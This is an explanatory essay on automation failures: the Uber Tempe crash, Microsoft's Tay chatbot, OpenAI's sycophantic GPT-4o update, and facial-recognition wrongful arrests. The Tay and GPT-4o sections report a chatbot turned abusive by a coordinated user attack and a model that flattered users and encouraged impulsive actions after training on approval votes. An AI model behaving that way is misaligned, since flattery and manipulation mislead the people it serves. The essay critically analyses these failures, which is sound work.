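Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

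Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator became responsible for the decision at the most dangerous moment without being told.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

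The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which fits that explanation. But her phone was already streaming before the car reached the public road, so her attention didn't simply drift during a dull drive. People also use phones in ordinary cars, and the investigators had no comparison with her behavior when driving one. The automation may have made watching television seem safe to her, but the evidence doesn't establish that this is why she watched it.

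Uber had also reduced its checks. Its test cars originally carried two employees, but about five months before the crash it began sending out operators alone. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras inside the cars, although between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

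The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that Uber had been complacent too, dropping the second employee because testing was going so well.

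When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the person driving looks away for several seconds. Two-person crews did no better than individuals in the flight simulations described earlier, but a colleague in the passenger seat would surely have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

### Tay and its users

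Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay was meant to get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individual users. The software decided what to post, and the people who talked to it in effect advised it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages within a day of its release, and the company took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

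Microsoft didn't explain what Tay's vulnerability was. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting abusive remarks and went on to generate its own. If Tay only repeated what users told it to, Microsoft could have removed that ability or filtered the output better. If Tay learned from the abuse, Microsoft also needed to limit how much a coordinated group could change its behaviour. Microsoft's statement supports only the broader conclusion that hostile users found a way to influence what Tay posted, although Tay is a familiar example of a chatbot corrupted by what it learned.

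Some of Microsoft's confidence came from XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. That experience was good evidence about XiaoIce's own users but weak evidence about strangers on Twitter who wanted an American chatbot to misbehave. The user studies had a similar limit, because volunteers who chat normally can show whether a product is pleasant to use, but adding more of them won't reveal what a determined attacker would try.

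Microsoft argued that developers can't predict every misuse and have to learn from mistakes, often in public. Any test would probably have missed some attacks. But the company could have learned the same lesson with less harm by opening its chatbot Tay to a few thousand accounts first, or by delaying Tay's posts so that staff could check a sample.

### An agreeable update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

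OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

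According to OpenAI, the votes were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weight of each signal or the results of training without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

No one judged whether each vote was sound before the training program used it, but people decided whether to release the updated model. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later said this was "the wrong call".

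The trial with users was not a fully independent check on the training, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback it had just started using as a training signal. If a model trained to get thumbs-up votes then gets them, that shows the training worked, but not that the answers are better. The expert testers were a better check because they judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's written principles as well as by their own taste.

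The problem is easier to see in hindsight. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A vague warning is weak evidence if testers feel that most updates are slightly off and most turn out fine, but OpenAI didn't report how often such warnings had been wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

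### A false match and a line-up

In June 2026, Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sued police over an arrest that followed a facial-recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, presents his allegations in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The police may dispute them.

Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man suspected of trying to lure a child. A facial-recognition program compared grainy surveillance photos of him with a database and returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up, and police used the match and the identification to get an arrest warrant. The process was human-led, because police decided to apply for the warrant and the court decided to grant it, using information from the software and the witness.

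According to the lawsuit, police didn't tell the court about evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. A McDonald's employee had said the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon's home was five hours from there, and he had denied to police that he had ever visited the city. The ACLU of Florida also says that a search of licence-plate readers found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

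The witness's choice in the line-up was weaker confirmation of the facial-recognition match than it appeared. The software searches for people who look like the culprit, so even a false match will often resemble him, while the other people in the line-up, called *fillers*, may not. A witness who picks the face closest to her memory will then tend to pick the match, even if she is honest and has never heard of the software.

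Suppose police believe there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and a witness picks out a guilty man 60% of the time. How much her choice should change their minds depends on how often she would pick him if he were innocent.

| How police found the suspect | Chance she picks him if innocent | Probability of guilt after she picks him |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his appearance | 10% | 86% |
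| A facial-recognition match | 50% | 55% |

With these numbers, an officer who treats the line-up as independent would be 86% sure when he should be 55% sure. The witness and the software both judge whether this man looks like the culprit, so their answers aren't independent even though the witness hasn't copied the software. To find out whether he was there, police need evidence that doesn't depend on his face. The licence-plate search provided such evidence, although it couldn't rule out that he had travelled in another car. Choosing fillers from the software's other close matches might also help, because an innocent match would then stand out less.

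The ACLU of Georgia counts at least seven people wrongfully arrested after line-ups tainted in this way. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams after a security guard picked him from a line-up. According to a report carried by TechYes, the guard hadn't witnessed the theft and so had no memory of the thief's face.

Williams's settlement with Detroit limits how police can act on a facial-recognition match. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that summarizes the terms, police may not go straight from a match to a line-up or base an arrest warrant on a match alone. Settlements elsewhere may only compensate the victim. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that in 2025 a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, whom police had jailed for nearly a week after a false match.

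The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches could have the same weakness. If both people only compare the same two photographs, a close lookalike could easily fool both.

### From one case to a rate

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism operates outside the laboratory and how it combines with other faults. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact. According to the companies' own simulations, so would the Volvo's braking system or the software Uber had developed by September 2018. The crash happened because all these protections were missing at once. An experiment that changes one thing at a time could miss such a combination.

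A single case can't show how often the mechanism occurs. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but nobody knows on how many of those trips the operator looked at a phone. The company could have estimated this by spot-checking trips at random and recording every result. Instead, it usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, and kept records only when it found one. The 18 offenders could therefore have been nearly all the operators who used phones or a small fraction of them.

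The count of wrongful arrests likewise cannot be converted into a rate without knowing how many facial-recognition searches police ran and how many led to arrests. It also omits wrongly arrested people whose innocence never came to light.

Investigations that start from a disaster can make its causes look more decisive than they were. The operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and no harm resulted. To learn how much such lapses raise the risk, investigators would have to compare the fatal trip with many uneventful ones.

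### Blaming the operator

The term "automation bias" can make an error sound like a flaw in the person who made it, even though someone else designed both the system and the job. After Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit for arresting her when she was eight months pregnant, police leaders defended their facial-recognition software and blamed a detective's handling of the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The detective may well have been at fault, but the department also changed its procedures, which suggests that its leaders didn't think better conduct by one detective would be enough.

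Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. The weak form resembles complacency, and they associate it with negligence. In the strong form, a person knows about contrary evidence but follows the system anyway, which they regard as giving up one's own judgment. The Tempe operator fits the weak form. If Dillon's allegations are true, the police who arrested him may fit the strong form, although they relied on a witness as well as software.

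Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that when an employer gives someone an unreasonable workload, her errors can fall outside automation bias. Before blaming her for not checking, an investigator who accepts this has to ask whether she had a real chance to check.

That limit wouldn't help the Tempe operator, who only had to look up. The better reply in her case is that a predictable lapse is also a design problem. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation, and concludes that Uber neither adequately recognized this risk nor developed effective measures against it. Because such lapses are typical, it was less reasonable for Uber to rely on her never having one.

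The company's failures don't excuse the operator, who broke a rule against using phones, but she and the company can both be responsible. The NTSB states that it doesn't assign blame, but readers could easily think its statement of probable cause does, because it puts the operator first and lists the company's failures as contributing factors.

Its six recommendations, by contrast, all went to organizations: Uber, the federal road-safety agency, the state of Arizona and an association of motor-vehicle administrators. Uber had already tried correcting individual operators, retraining nine of the 18 it caught with phones and dismissing the other nine, but it still sent operators out alone and rarely checked the cameras.
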